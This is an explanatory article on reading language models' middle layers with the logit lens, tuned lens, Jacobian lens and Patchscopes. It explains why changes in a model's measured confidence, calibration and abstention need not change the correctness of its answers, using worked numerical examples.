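# Logit-lens readings of a model's confidence, and why changing confidence need not change correctness

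## How a layer is read, and how confidence differs from correctness

The logit lens is a method for reading the middle layers of a language model. The model passes its input through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and converts the last layer's output into a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the output of each middle layer, which gives a set of probabilities at every depth. Researchers often treat these successive sets as a record of the model's confidence forming layer by layer.

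Confidence and correctness are different quantities. A model can put 90% of its probability on a wrong answer, and an edit to its internal state can lower that to 50% while the wrong answer remains the most probable. Anyone who reads confidence from the layers or changes it therefore has to specify what changed: the probability, the confidence the model reports when asked, its choice to answer at all, or the answer. The experiments on this mostly use open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters) with up to about 30 billion parameters, and short factual or multiple-choice questions, where right and wrong are easy to tell apart. They provide much weaker evidence about long free-form answers or the largest commercial systems.

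### From a stack of layers to a probability

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In an example from *PatchLens*, a browser tool that teaches these methods to non-experts (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), the model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. For each token, the model looks up a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Each layer then computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. Part of the update comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and part comes from a multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on each position alone.

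The running total at one position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as a plain sum. After layer l it is

h_l = h_0 + (all the updates from layers 1 to l)

where h_0 is the vector for the token itself. Because layers add to the stream and never replace it, a vector from the middle of the stack has the same length and, to some extent, the same layout as the one that comes out at the end.

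Three operations turn the final vector into a prediction. Final normalisation rescales it to a standard size. In the version called LayerNorm this means subtracting the mean of the numbers, dividing by their standard deviation, and applying a scale and a shift that the model learned in training; a common variant, RMSNorm, leaves out the subtraction. Next comes the unembedding, a matrix W_U with one row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the vector by this matrix gives each token a score, its logit. Softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

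p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i. Suppose a question has four options, A to D, only those four letters count, and their logits are 2, 1, 0 and 0. Raising e to each logit gives 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which sum to 12.11. Dividing each by the sum gives A a probability of 0.61, B 0.22, and C and D 0.08 each. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all four doesn't change the probabilities. Multiplying all four by the same number, other than 1, does change them.

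### The lens and its hypothetical readings

In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist tried the closing steps on vectors from the middle of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and described the result in the post *interpreting GPT*. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, 1,600 numbers in each vector and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. With the normalisation written out, as Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, do, the lens reading at layer l is

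p_l = softmax(W_U · Norm(h_l))

The test passage was the abstract of the paper on GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. After the fragment "an aut", the middle layers ranked "oreceptor" first, and later layers settled on the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the top guess changed from "million" to a comma, though the abstract continues with "billion". In the second case the layers converged smoothly on a wrong continuation, so convergence doesn't by itself show that a guess is correct.

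In another of the post's examples, by contrast, GPT-2 correctly predicted a second "plasma" in a text that had already used the phrase "when people say plasma", but the word ranked low in the lens readings until the very last layers. The information needed to copy it must have already been somewhere in the network, in a form the lens did not pick up. The post warns that the lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it".

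How literally should one take a middle-layer reading? Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, answer this by writing the model's real output in terms of any middle layer:

output = softmax(W_U · Norm(h_l + all the updates still to come))

The logit lens is this expression with the remaining updates set to zero. At the last layer no updates remain, so the lens reading equals the model's output. At any earlier layer, it gives the output the model would produce if the later layers changed nothing. Those layers do make changes, so a token that leads at layer 10 may lose to another by layer 20, as Lincroft and colleagues caution. Barez and colleagues add that the lens is correlational, because it recovers what someone can decode from a vector, which need not be what the later layers use. Middle-layer readings also have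 systematic biases towards some tokens, another reason to be careful about calling a probability at layer 15 "the model's confidence at layer 15".

### Several quantities called confidence

Even at the last layer, where the reading is exact, "confidence" has several meanings. Three of them come straight from the logits. The answer probability is the probability of the option the model picks, 0.61 in the example. The answer margin is the top logit minus the second-highest, here 2 − 1 = 1. Entropy measures how spread out the whole distribution is. With four options, it ranges from 0 bits, when one option has all the probability, to 2 bits, when all four are equally likely. In the example it is 1.51 bits.

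The margin and the answer probability usually rise and fall together, but they can disagree. If the logits for A, B, C and D change from 2, 1, 0, 0 to 2, 1, 1, 1, A's margin over B is still 1, but its probability drops from 0.61 to 0.48 because C and D now take a larger share. Confidence also depends on which tokens are counted. Joshi and colleagues define it over the whole vocabulary, whereas other researchers count only the option letters. Under the vocabulary-wide definition, measured confidence falls when some of the probability shifts to an irrelevant token, even if A's lead over B is unchanged.

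Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "90%" or "very likely". The model generates those tokens in a separate prediction, and no arithmetic links them to the 0.61. Willingness to answer is another behaviour, the choice between answering and declining with something like "I don't know".

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) measured several confidence signals in the same models. The first phase recorded the probability over the options, stated confidence as a verbal category and stated confidence as a number, and the second phase let the model abstain. The three signals were only partly correlated with one another. For every pairing of model and dataset, the models abstained more often on questions they had got wrong than on those they had got right, so willingness to answer carried some information about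 correctness. Answer probability seems to be related to abstention, but only weakly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), it predicted GPT-4o's abstentions with an R² of 0.153 after recalibration and 0.063 before it, where 1 would be perfect prediction. The study also tested stated confidence as a separate predictor.

A model's stated confidence can also differ from its decisions about whether to answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) relied on stated confidence because commercial models often don't provide access to probabilities or activations. It acknowledges that a model's internal probability might match those decisions more closely than its stated confidence does. So far, experiments that shift one of these quantities have shown a change only in that quantity.

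### Scoring confidence against the truth

One can compute all of the above without an answer key, but correctness and the measures that relate confidence to it require one. To illustrate these measures, we can extend the example to 200 questions. On 100 harder questions, the logits are 2, 1, 0 and 0 in some order, so the answer probability is 0.61. On 100 easier ones, they are 4, 1, 0 and 0, so it is 0.92. We assume the model gets 61 of the harder questions and 92 of the easier ones right.

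Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, here 153 out of 200, or 76.5%. This figure means little unless we know which questions it covers, as the discussion of abstention will show.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the frequency of being right. In the illustration of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, if a model makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, 80 of them should be correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence within each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

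ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m, n is the total, and acc_m and conf_m are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. The imaginary model is right 61% of the time when its confidence is 0.61 and 92% of the time when it is 0.92, so its ECE is practically zero. Published values depend somewhat on the binning. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins, while *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) uses ten by default. The latter also points out that ECE treats a score as the probability of being correct, which a token's probability need not be, since it is primarily a prediction about text.

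Discrimination is how well a signal ranks right answers above wrong ones. AUROC measures it as the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) states the usual rule that ties count as half, so a signal with no information scores 0.5. A perfect ranking scores 1. The 200 questions give 153 × 47 = 7,191 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 3,588 pairs and lower confidence in 488, and the other 3,115 are ties, so the AUROC is 0.72.

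Good calibration does not guarantee good discrimination. If the model had reported 0.765 on all 200 questions, its ECE would be zero but its AUROC would be 0.5, the degenerate case that *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes. A model can also discriminate well while being poorly calibrated, since *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) observes that inflating all confidences by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged. For that reason, *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) preferred AUROC for stated confidence, which is often off in scale but may still rank answers usefully.

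A milder version of the split appears in real data. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a verbal, a behavioural and an internal signal and found ECEs of 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, too close to separate statistically. Yet the behavioural signal, which is based on consensus, had more than twice the resolution of the verbal one. Resolution is the degree to which accuracy differs between low-confidence and high-confidence answers. ECE alone would have given no reason to prefer any of the three signals, though the ECE comparison is rough because each figure pools somewhat different questions.

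When a model may decline to answer, its coverage is the share of questions it answers. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) sets out the standard scheme, in which the model answers when its confidence score reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. Accuracy on the answered questions is measured separately from accuracy on the full set. With a threshold of 0.7 on answer probability, the imaginary model answers only the easier hundred questions, so its coverage is 50% and its accuracy on those questions is 92%. With a threshold of 0.6, it answers all 200, and its accuracy is 76.5%.

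### Rescaling, abstaining and reordering

In the earlier example of a single question with logits 2, 1, 0 and 0, doubling the logits to 4, 2, 0 and 0 raises the probability of A from 0.61 to 0.85 and cuts the entropy to 0.74 bits. Halving them to 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 lowers the probability of A to 0.43 and raises the entropy to 1.87 bits. By any of the logit-based measures, the model is much more confident after doubling and much less confident after halving, but its answer is A in all three cases.

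If B is the true answer, the model is wrong whether its confidence is 0.43, 0.61 or 0.85. Lower confidence is arguably better here, since it gives someone relying on the output more warning, but shrinking the logits never puts B ahead. To correct the answer, a change must raise B's logit by more than 1 relative to the leading answer's. Adding 1.5 to B's logit alone, for instance, makes the scores 2, 2.5, 0 and 0. The model then correctly picks B with a probability of 0.56, slightly below the 0.61 it gave the wrong answer before the change.

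An intervention on a model's confidence can therefore have three kinds of effect. Rescaling stretches or shrinks the scores without changing their order. Shifting the abstention point changes which questions the model answers. Reordering puts a different option on top, and is the only one of the three that can make a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. The 200 questions show how easy it is to mistake one effect for another.

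| | Logits halved | Original logits | Logits doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability, harder hundred | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Answer probability, easier hundred | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.997 |
| Accuracy on all 200 | 76.5% | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| ECE | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Coverage at a threshold of 0.7 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Accuracy among answered questions | none answered | 92% | 76.5% |

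The bottom two rows are easy to misread. Doubling the logits leaves every preferred option unchanged, but it raises the model's confidence on the harder hundred questions above a fixed threshold, so accuracy on answered questions falls from 92% to 76.5%. Someone who looked only at answered questions might conclude that the edit had damaged the model's knowledge. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.6 produces the same drop without changing the logits. Conversely, an intervention that makes a model abstain more often can appear to make it more knowledgeable. Comparing accuracy on a fixed set of questions, and recording the model's preferred answer even when it abstains, avoids these mistakes.

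Real interventions seldom multiply every logit by the same factor. Adding a direction to the residual stream may raise one option's logit, flatten the differences among the others, and make "I don't know" more likely, all at once. Experimenters can still separate these three effects if they record enough data.

### What temperature scaling leaves alone

Temperature scaling, a standard fix for overconfident networks that Guo and colleagues popularised, only rescales the logits, dividing each one by the same positive number T. Setting T = 2 halves the logits, and T = 0.5 doubles them. Engineers choose the T that gives the correct answers in a held-out set of examples the highest likelihood, then keep it fixed. On a 110-layer network that sorts images into a hundred classes, this reduced ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. Accuracy could not change, because the largest logit is still the largest after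 they are all divided by T.

Dividing the logits by a temperature T is guaranteed to leave AUROC unchanged only when each question has two options. AUROC depends on how confidence ranks one question against another, and dividing by T always preserves the order of options within a question but not always the order of questions. With two options, the answer probability depends only on the margin between them, so the questions stay in the same order. With three or more, the order can change. Rabanser and Papernot construct a three-option example in which one question has logits −2, −3 and −3, and the other has 0, −0.1 and −3. At T = 1 the answer probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512, so the first question ranks higher. At T = 3 they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second ranks higher. Raising the temperature lowers the top option's probability more when it has two moderate rivals than when it has one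 close rival and one very unlikely one.

It is less clear how often this matters. Rabanser and Papernot expect such swaps to be rare, and in their image-classification tests, temperature scaling improved ECE while ranking quality stayed about the same. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), which covers 523 image classifiers, found that temperature scaling mostly improved AUROC too. Both results come from vision, so they are only indirect evidence about language models. It is safest to recompute AUROC after any rescaling. Accuracy doesn't change, because the swaps happen between questions and each question's top option stays the same.

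### Counting answers that change

If rescaling never changes accuracy, it is tempting to argue in the other direction and take unchanged accuracy as proof that an intervention only rescaled. The argument fails, because right answers that turn wrong can cancel wrong answers that turn right. *Learn Here, Move Less Elsewhere* (2026), which compares models before and after further training, gives the bookkeeping. Let F be the number of questions that went from right to wrong, G the number that went from wrong to right, and W the number that went from one wrong answer to another. Over n questions,

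change in accuracy = (G − F) / n

share of answers changed = (F + G + W) / n

If 10 of the 200 answers change from right to wrong, 10 from wrong to right, and 5 from one wrong option to another, accuracy stays at 76.5% even though one answer in eight has changed. Unchanged accuracy is therefore not enough to show pure rescaling, which requires F, G and W all to be zero.

Cancellation on this scale is common. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) studied compression in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, mainly quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. Across seven benchmarks, the compressed models stayed within about 2% of the original accuracy, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. This count leaves out W, the changes from one wrong answer to another. Including them would have raised the number of changed answers by 43% on MMLU, a multiple-choice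 benchmark with four options.

Dutta and colleagues attribute this close cancellation to differences in margin, the gap between the top two options, which they measure in probability instead of logits. For Llama2-70b chat on MMLU, the average margin was 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Small disturbances more easily change answers with small margins, so they change a larger share of the wrong answers. Without this difference, random damage should lose far more right answers than it gains, because most answers start out right, and a right answer can change to any of three wrong options while a wrong answer has only one right option. One 4-bit compression method changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. At those rates, a model that gets 65 questions in 100 right would lose about three right answers and change between four and five wrong ones.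 If half of those changed wrong answers became correct, accuracy would fall by about one point even though about eight answers had changed.

Some of that movement may have nothing to do with the intervention, since a model can answer the same question differently on two identical runs. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) changed the collection of documents from which a question-answering system retrieves its evidence, and counted only the disagreement beyond what repeated runs produced anyway. For the model V4-Flash on 100 questions, this excess was 6.25 percentage points by exact wording and 9.25 by meaning, with no change in accuracy. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that makes a similar correction for compressed models, subtracting the flips caused by a restart, a different software engine or a different batch of inputs alone. It also cites Almeida Felicio's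 finding across 19 language models that the rate of flips is close to the average distance between the original and compressed probability distributions. Average accuracy can fail to show that distance at all, but counting flips question by question detects it.

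## What different lenses report from the same layer

The model's top answer is unambiguous at the last layer, but at a middle layer it depends on the lens, the method used to turn the vector into words. Several lenses exist, and on the same vector they can produce different top tokens, or the same top token with very different probabilities. A confidence measured at a middle layer therefore depends partly on the lens.

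### Why the plain lens can misread a layer

The plain logit lens applies the model's output step to a middle layer's vector, which works only if the middle layers store information in the same layout as the last one. In a toy model with two tokens, A and B, and no normalisation, each vector has two numbers, and the output step uses the first as A's logit and the second as B's. A middle layer holds the vector (0, 2), and the later layers always swap the two numbers, so the final vector is (2, 0) and the model gives A a probability of 0.88. The plain lens, applied to (0, 2), gives B a probability of 0.88 because it skips the swap, even though the layer contains everything needed to predict A.

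In real models, the coordinates drift gradually from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues compared layers of Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, by how the numbers in their vectors vary together. Layers further apart were less similar, and the last layer often differed sharply from those just before it. A few positions in the vector also carry very large values at some depths but not at others, which can distort the readings of a lens that relies on them. In more than half of the layers of two other open models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the plain lens's top-ranked token was often the one the model had just read. A high probability for that token reflects the input and shouldn't be read as confidence in a prediction.

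The plain lens also favours some tokens systematically. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability of each token over many positions in a text, once for the lens and once for the model's final output, and compared the two averages by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a reference distribution p and another distribution q, this is

KL(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i · log₂(p_i / q_i)

The divergence between a lens's reading and the model's output is zero when the two are identical. If a model's output over four options is 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08, and a lens gives 0.25 to each, the divergence is 0.49 bits. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the plain lens was off by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. Pythia 12B is 75 times the size of Pythia 160M, but by the same measure their outputs are only 0.0068 bits apart.

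Belrose and colleagues conclude from this bias that one can't interpret the sequence of readings as a belief that the model updates on new evidence. New evidence may raise or lower a rational agent's confidence, but nobody should be able to predict which way it will move on average. Suppose the plain lens tends to give "the" too little probability at layer 10. Anyone who knows this can predict that the probability of "the" will rise by the last layer. So when a token's probability rises from layer to layer, part of the increase may just be the lens's error shrinking.

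### Fitting a correction for each layer

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed as a remedy, corrects the vector before the output step. The plain lens treats all remaining updates as zero, yet the later layers may add something substantial on average, so the tuned lens adds a constant vector b_l in their place. It also multiplies the vector by a matrix A_l, which can undo a change of coordinates:

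tuned lens reading at layer l = softmax(W_U · Norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

In the two-token example, the matrix that swaps the two numbers turns (0, 2) into (2, 0), and the lens then gives A a probability of 0.88. Each layer has its own matrix and constant, which together are called an affine map. GPT-2 Small's vectors have 768 numbers, so each layer's map has about 590,000 fitted values.

To fit the lens, researchers freeze the model, run it on ordinary text, and record the vectors at each layer and the final output. Each matrix starts as the identity, which leaves a vector unchanged, so the tuned lens begins close to the plain one. Training then adjusts A_l and b_l to reduce the KL divergence from the final output to the lens reading. Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each and evaluated the result on separate text. The training target is the model's own output,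 not the actual next word in the text. Training on the actual next word would push the lens to learn facts about language that the model lacks.

Across models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much less bias than the plain one, and its readings were closer to the final output. A lens fitted to one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers with only a modest loss. A lens fitted to the base model LLaMA 13B also transferred well to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it.

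*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) compares readings layer by layer on GPT-2 Small, whose 12 layers are numbered 0 to 11. The test text was 204,800 tokens from Wikipedia articles. The table gives the share of positions where each reading's top token was correct.

| Layer | Plain lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 8.6% | 16.2% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
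| 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

"Correct" here must mean matching the text's real next token, because matching the model's own output would give 100% at layer 11. At layer 5, the plain lens is correct 8.6% of the time, while a lens with a linear correction is correct 16.2% of the time on the same vectors. Someone using only the plain lens would therefore find about half of the information that a linear correction can recover at that depth. At layer 11, the two lenses give the same result because there is nothing left to correct.

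In Balogh's comparison, the tuned lens ranked the right token first at some depth for 47% of positions, but the model's final output was right for only 39%. So for about 8% of positions, an earlier reading was right and the output was wrong. Some of these early readings were probably right by luck, since a reading that usually ranks a common word like "the" first will sometimes be right. The 8% therefore probably overstates how often the model had the answer and then lost it.

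### Whose guess is it?

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) studied those early proposals by cutting Wikipedia passages at random points and recording the tuned lens's top token at each layer of four open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens at the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens in the language, compared with about a third at the output. The model later replaced almost 80% of these early proposals. When the top token at the first layer was outside the thousand most frequent, the model replaced it nearly every time.

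Gupta and colleagues interpret this as the model guessing from word frequencies until it has gathered enough context. In the same early layers, however, most of the plain lens's top tokens are rare. They attribute the rare tokens to the plain lens failing to decode early vectors, since rare tokens make up nearly all of the vocabulary and so dominate any noisy ranking. That explanation seems right, but it doesn't establish whether the frequent tokens come from the model or from the tuned lens.

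*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) gives a specific reason to suspect the lens. In a tuned lens for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the fitted matrix did almost nothing in roughly the first third of the network. Nearly all of the difference from the plain lens there came from the constant b_l, which is the same for every input. Such a constant can reflect which words are common, but it can't carry information about a particular sentence.

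Gupta and colleagues ran two checks for this kind of bias. They first found that the tuned lens gives frequent tokens about the same average probability as the final output does. This is weak evidence, because a lens that ignored its input and always produced the average output would pass too. They then retrained the lens with the influence of "the" on the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top token in the early layers, which is harder to explain as a side effect of training.

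A lens that always proposed the same token would be right about as often as that token occurs, and Gupta and colleagues report that "the" makes up 4% to 5% of the text they used. In Balogh's figures, the tuned lens for GPT-2 Small scores 9.0% at layer 0, so in that model it must be using something about the input. Early vectors probably contain a little information about the next token, and the constant supplies what the later layers add on average. Whether or not that is right, a probability of 0.3 for "the" at the first layer shouldn't be taken to mean that the model is 30% sure the next token is "the".

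Gupta and colleagues tracked the rank of the answer options across layers on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and on a sentiment task where the answer is "positive" or "negative". In Pythia-6.9B, the valid options rose to the top of the readings in about the first half of the layers, and the model settled on one of them only later. Until then, the leading option on MMLU kept changing, with some bias towards A, and on the sentiment task "positive" led on average until the last layer. A lead for A in the middle layers can therefore reflect a bias towards the letter itself.

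An experiment that doesn't use a lens supports the division into two stages. Gupta and colleagues replaced the vector at the answer position in an MMLU question with the corresponding vector from a sentiment question. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter from A to D when they did this in the early layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in later layers.

### Predicting the output without reading the layer

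The tuned lens is trained only to match the model's final output, so its reading estimates that output from what a linear correction can extract from one layer. This estimate can differ from what the layer represents or what later layers use. The difference is visible when a model has to compute an intermediate result that never appears in its answer.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a question whose answer, "red", depends on first identifying the planet Mars. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network. The plain lens produced fragments such as "vah" until about 58%, then showed "Mars" and then "red". The tuned lens did include some intermediate words, but its predictions of the output pushed them down the ranking. This prompt was one of six chosen to illustrate the difference, but the pattern held in a larger test. On six sets of prompts with known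 intermediate words, the tuned lens recovered fewer of those words than the plain lens did, and almost none on two of the sets.

An early, confident "red" from the tuned lens thus means that "red" is predictable from that layer, not that the model has finished computing the answer there. The tuned lens predicts the output better at every depth, but Gurnee and colleagues found the cruder plain lens more useful for finding out what the model is doing on the way to that output.

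A lens can also be trained to match the truth instead of the model's output. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They showed six open models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that move between unseen states and emit a letter at each step. Because they had built the processes, they knew the correct probability of every next letter. They also knew the belief state, which is the set of probabilities an ideal observer would give to the unseen states after reading the letters so far.

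Linear probes recovered this belief state from the residual stream, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 across models and processes. Balcells and colleagues then fitted tuned lenses to the true next-letter probabilities. For most combinations of model and process, the lens readings were closer to those probabilities than the model's own output. The residual stream apparently contained predictive information that the output did not fully reflect.

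A standard tuned lens is trained to match the model's output, so a perfect fit can only equal that output, and this result doesn't show that such a lens is more accurate than the model. A lens trained on true probabilities can also contribute information it learned in training, a risk that Belrose and colleagues avoided by training on the output. A separate test provides evidence that the model itself uses the belief state. Replacing the belief state with a different one moved the output towards the predictions that the new one implied, most effectively in the last third of the layers, whereas inserting a random belief state had no such effect.

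The belief state also contains more information than a prediction of the next letter, because two different beliefs about the unseen states can imply the same next-letter probabilities. For some of the processes, the probes recovered more of the belief state than one could reconstruct from those probabilities alone. A lens that outputs a distribution over next tokens would miss that extra information even with a perfect fit. The belief updating in this study happens as each letter of the text arrives, so it does not justify interpreting one position's readings across layers as updating, an interpretation Belrose and colleagues warned against.

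### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed a third lens, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) presented to general readers in July 2026. It replaces fitting with a measurement of cause and effect. If one nudges a single number in a middle-layer vector very slightly and lets the model run on, each number in the final vector moves by some amount. The table of all these sensitivities is the Jacobian matrix. Because attention carries information forward, a nudge at position t can also change the final vectors at later positions t′. Gurnee and colleagues computed the sensitivities for 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each and averaged them over sequences and positions:

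J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t over texts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens reading at layer l = softmax(W_U · Norm(J_l h_l))

Setting J_l to the identity matrix gives the plain lens. In the two-token example, the later layers always swap the two numbers, so the Jacobian is the swap matrix and the Jacobian lens correctly gives A.

The Jacobian lens ranks words by how strongly a vector pushes the model toward outputting them, now or later, averaged over many contexts. Its values still sum to 1, but a value of 0.4 for "Mars" does not mean a 40% chance that the next token is "Mars". Through most of the network, the Jacobian lens was further from the model's next-token distribution than the plain lens was. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as an advantage because they wanted to find the concepts the model was using, not predict its output. On the planet question, the Jacobian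 lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". It recovered more intermediate words than the other lenses on all six sets of prompts.

Interventions suggest that the model uses what the Jacobian lens finds. When asked to think of a sport and name it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said "Soccer". After experimenters swapped the lens directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", it said "Rugby". Across 14 categories, similar swaps brought the new word into the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials. On two-step questions, removing a direction given by the Jacobian lens disturbed the output about twice as much as removing a direction given by either of the other lenses.

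In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens's readings were mostly noise in the first third of the model, made sense from about 38% to 92% of the way through, and then switched to the next token. To check that the lower boundary wasn't an artefact of the lens, Gurnee and colleagues fed the model blends of two country names in varying proportions and measured where the resulting vector lay between the two pure cases. Before about 38%, the vector followed the proportions smoothly, but after that it jumped to one country or the other. This measurement doesn't involve the lens, so something does seem to change at that depth, although the early layers may still contain content that the lens can't pick up. Even between 38% and 92%, some readings are hard to interpret, and the lens can't directly name a concept that takes more than one token.

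Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest Jacobian lens directions at each position over a band of layers. Scores on two-step questions collapsed, and scores on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce a fact itself, fell well below those of a smaller Anthropic model. Scores on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, barely changed. The model seems able to choose between given options without the directions most prominent in this lens, so what a clear Jacobian lens reading shows on a multiple-choice question need not be the basis of the answer.

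A later paper, *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), disputes what the average means. It shows that if middle-layer vectors followed a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the average Jacobian would equal the matrix from an ordinary least-squares regression of later final vectors on the middle one. The lens would then give the best linear forecast of what the model is about to represent. Real readings depart from this because the later layers are not linear and the vectors are not Gaussian. In the open model Qwen3-8B, the errors from both sources were larger in layers further from the output. This could explain why early readings are noisy even if the early layers carry meaning.

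Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that a model's vectors are too far from Gaussian for the regression argument, since a few of their values are enormous. They add that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it, and illustrate this with four open models. In the two-token example, if the later layers swap the two numbers in half of all contexts but not in the other half, the average Jacobian has 0.5 in every entry. It turns (0, 2) into (1, 1), so the lens gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each. This apparent uncertainty comes entirely from the averaging, because in every actual context the model is 88% confident in one of the two tokens.

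Ostrow and colleagues work out which directions survive the average. For a direction v,

‖J v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

where a is the average size of the effect of a nudge along v, ρ_τ is how consistent the effect is across later positions, and ρ_c is how consistent it is across contexts. Both ρ values lie between 0 and 1. A document's topic would score well on all three. A feature with a strong effect that reverses from one context to another would almost disappear. This doesn't refute Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, and Ostrow and colleagues leave open whether the lens finds a "workspace". It does mean that absence from a Jacobian reading is poor evidence of absence from the layer, particularly for something as tied to one question as the model's support for option B.

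### When 99% agreement sits beside 75%

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked how often several methods agree on the same reasoning steps in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, a study of when models settle on an answer while writing out their reasoning. At the end of each step, they used the plain lens to find the probability of the correct answer's token, and counted the model as committed if this exceeded 0.3. The tuned lens gave the same yes-or-no result in at least 99.2% of cases on four combinations of model and benchmark.

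They also compared the plain lens with Patchscopes, which uses the model as its own decoder. The experimenter copies a vector from one run of the model and uses it to replace the vector at a chosen position in a second run, on a different prompt. That prompt might consist of a few words, each repeated after an arrow, followed by a placeholder. If the inserted vector represents Mars, the model should continue the text with "Mars". Unlike the other lenses, Patchscopes can produce whole phrases, but it takes more computation. Gurnee and colleagues also caution that such free-text methods can produce descriptions with no basis in the vector.

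Patchscopes and the plain lens agreed on 75.6% of steps at middle depth and 74.7% at the final layer. In nearly all the other steps, roughly 24% of the total at both depths, only Patchscopes detected the answer. Only the plain lens detected it in 0.0% of steps at middle depth and 1.5% at the final layer. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the plain lens is conservative and seldom detects a commitment that isn't there.

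That conclusion about false alarms is reasonable, but the final-layer figure also suggests that the methods measure different things. At the final layer, the plain lens gives the model's actual next-token probabilities, so the extra answers Patchscopes finds there can't be next-token predictions that the plain lens misread. In the middle of a chain of reasoning, the next token is often the start of another sentence, even when the vector contains enough information to recover the answer. Patchscopes also runs the inserted vector through further layers, which could complete a calculation that the original layer had only begun. Finding the answer this way shows that the model can compute it from the vector, but is weaker evidence that the model had already computed it.

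The 99.2% is the share of steps on which the two lenses' probabilities fall on the same side of 0.3. This comparison treats probabilities of 0.35 and 0.95 as the same and 0.29 and 0.31 as different. Agreement can also be high because both probabilities are nearly always below 0.3. If each lens exceeded 0.3 on four steps in a thousand, and never on the same ones, they would still agree on 99.2% of steps. The percentage supports Li and colleagues' use of a threshold, but it doesn't establish that the two lenses give similar probabilities.

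### Agreement and confidence

If the plain, tuned and Jacobian lenses all rank A first at some middle layer, the strength of that evidence depends on how independent the lenses are. All three end with the same normalisation and unembedding, the tuned lens is initialised at the identity matrix, and all three converge on the model's output in the last few layers, so agreement there is practically guaranteed. Agreement at earlier layers is more informative, especially if Patchscopes, which doesn't map the vector straight to a token, also yields A. It would then be hard to dismiss A as an artefact of one set of coordinates.

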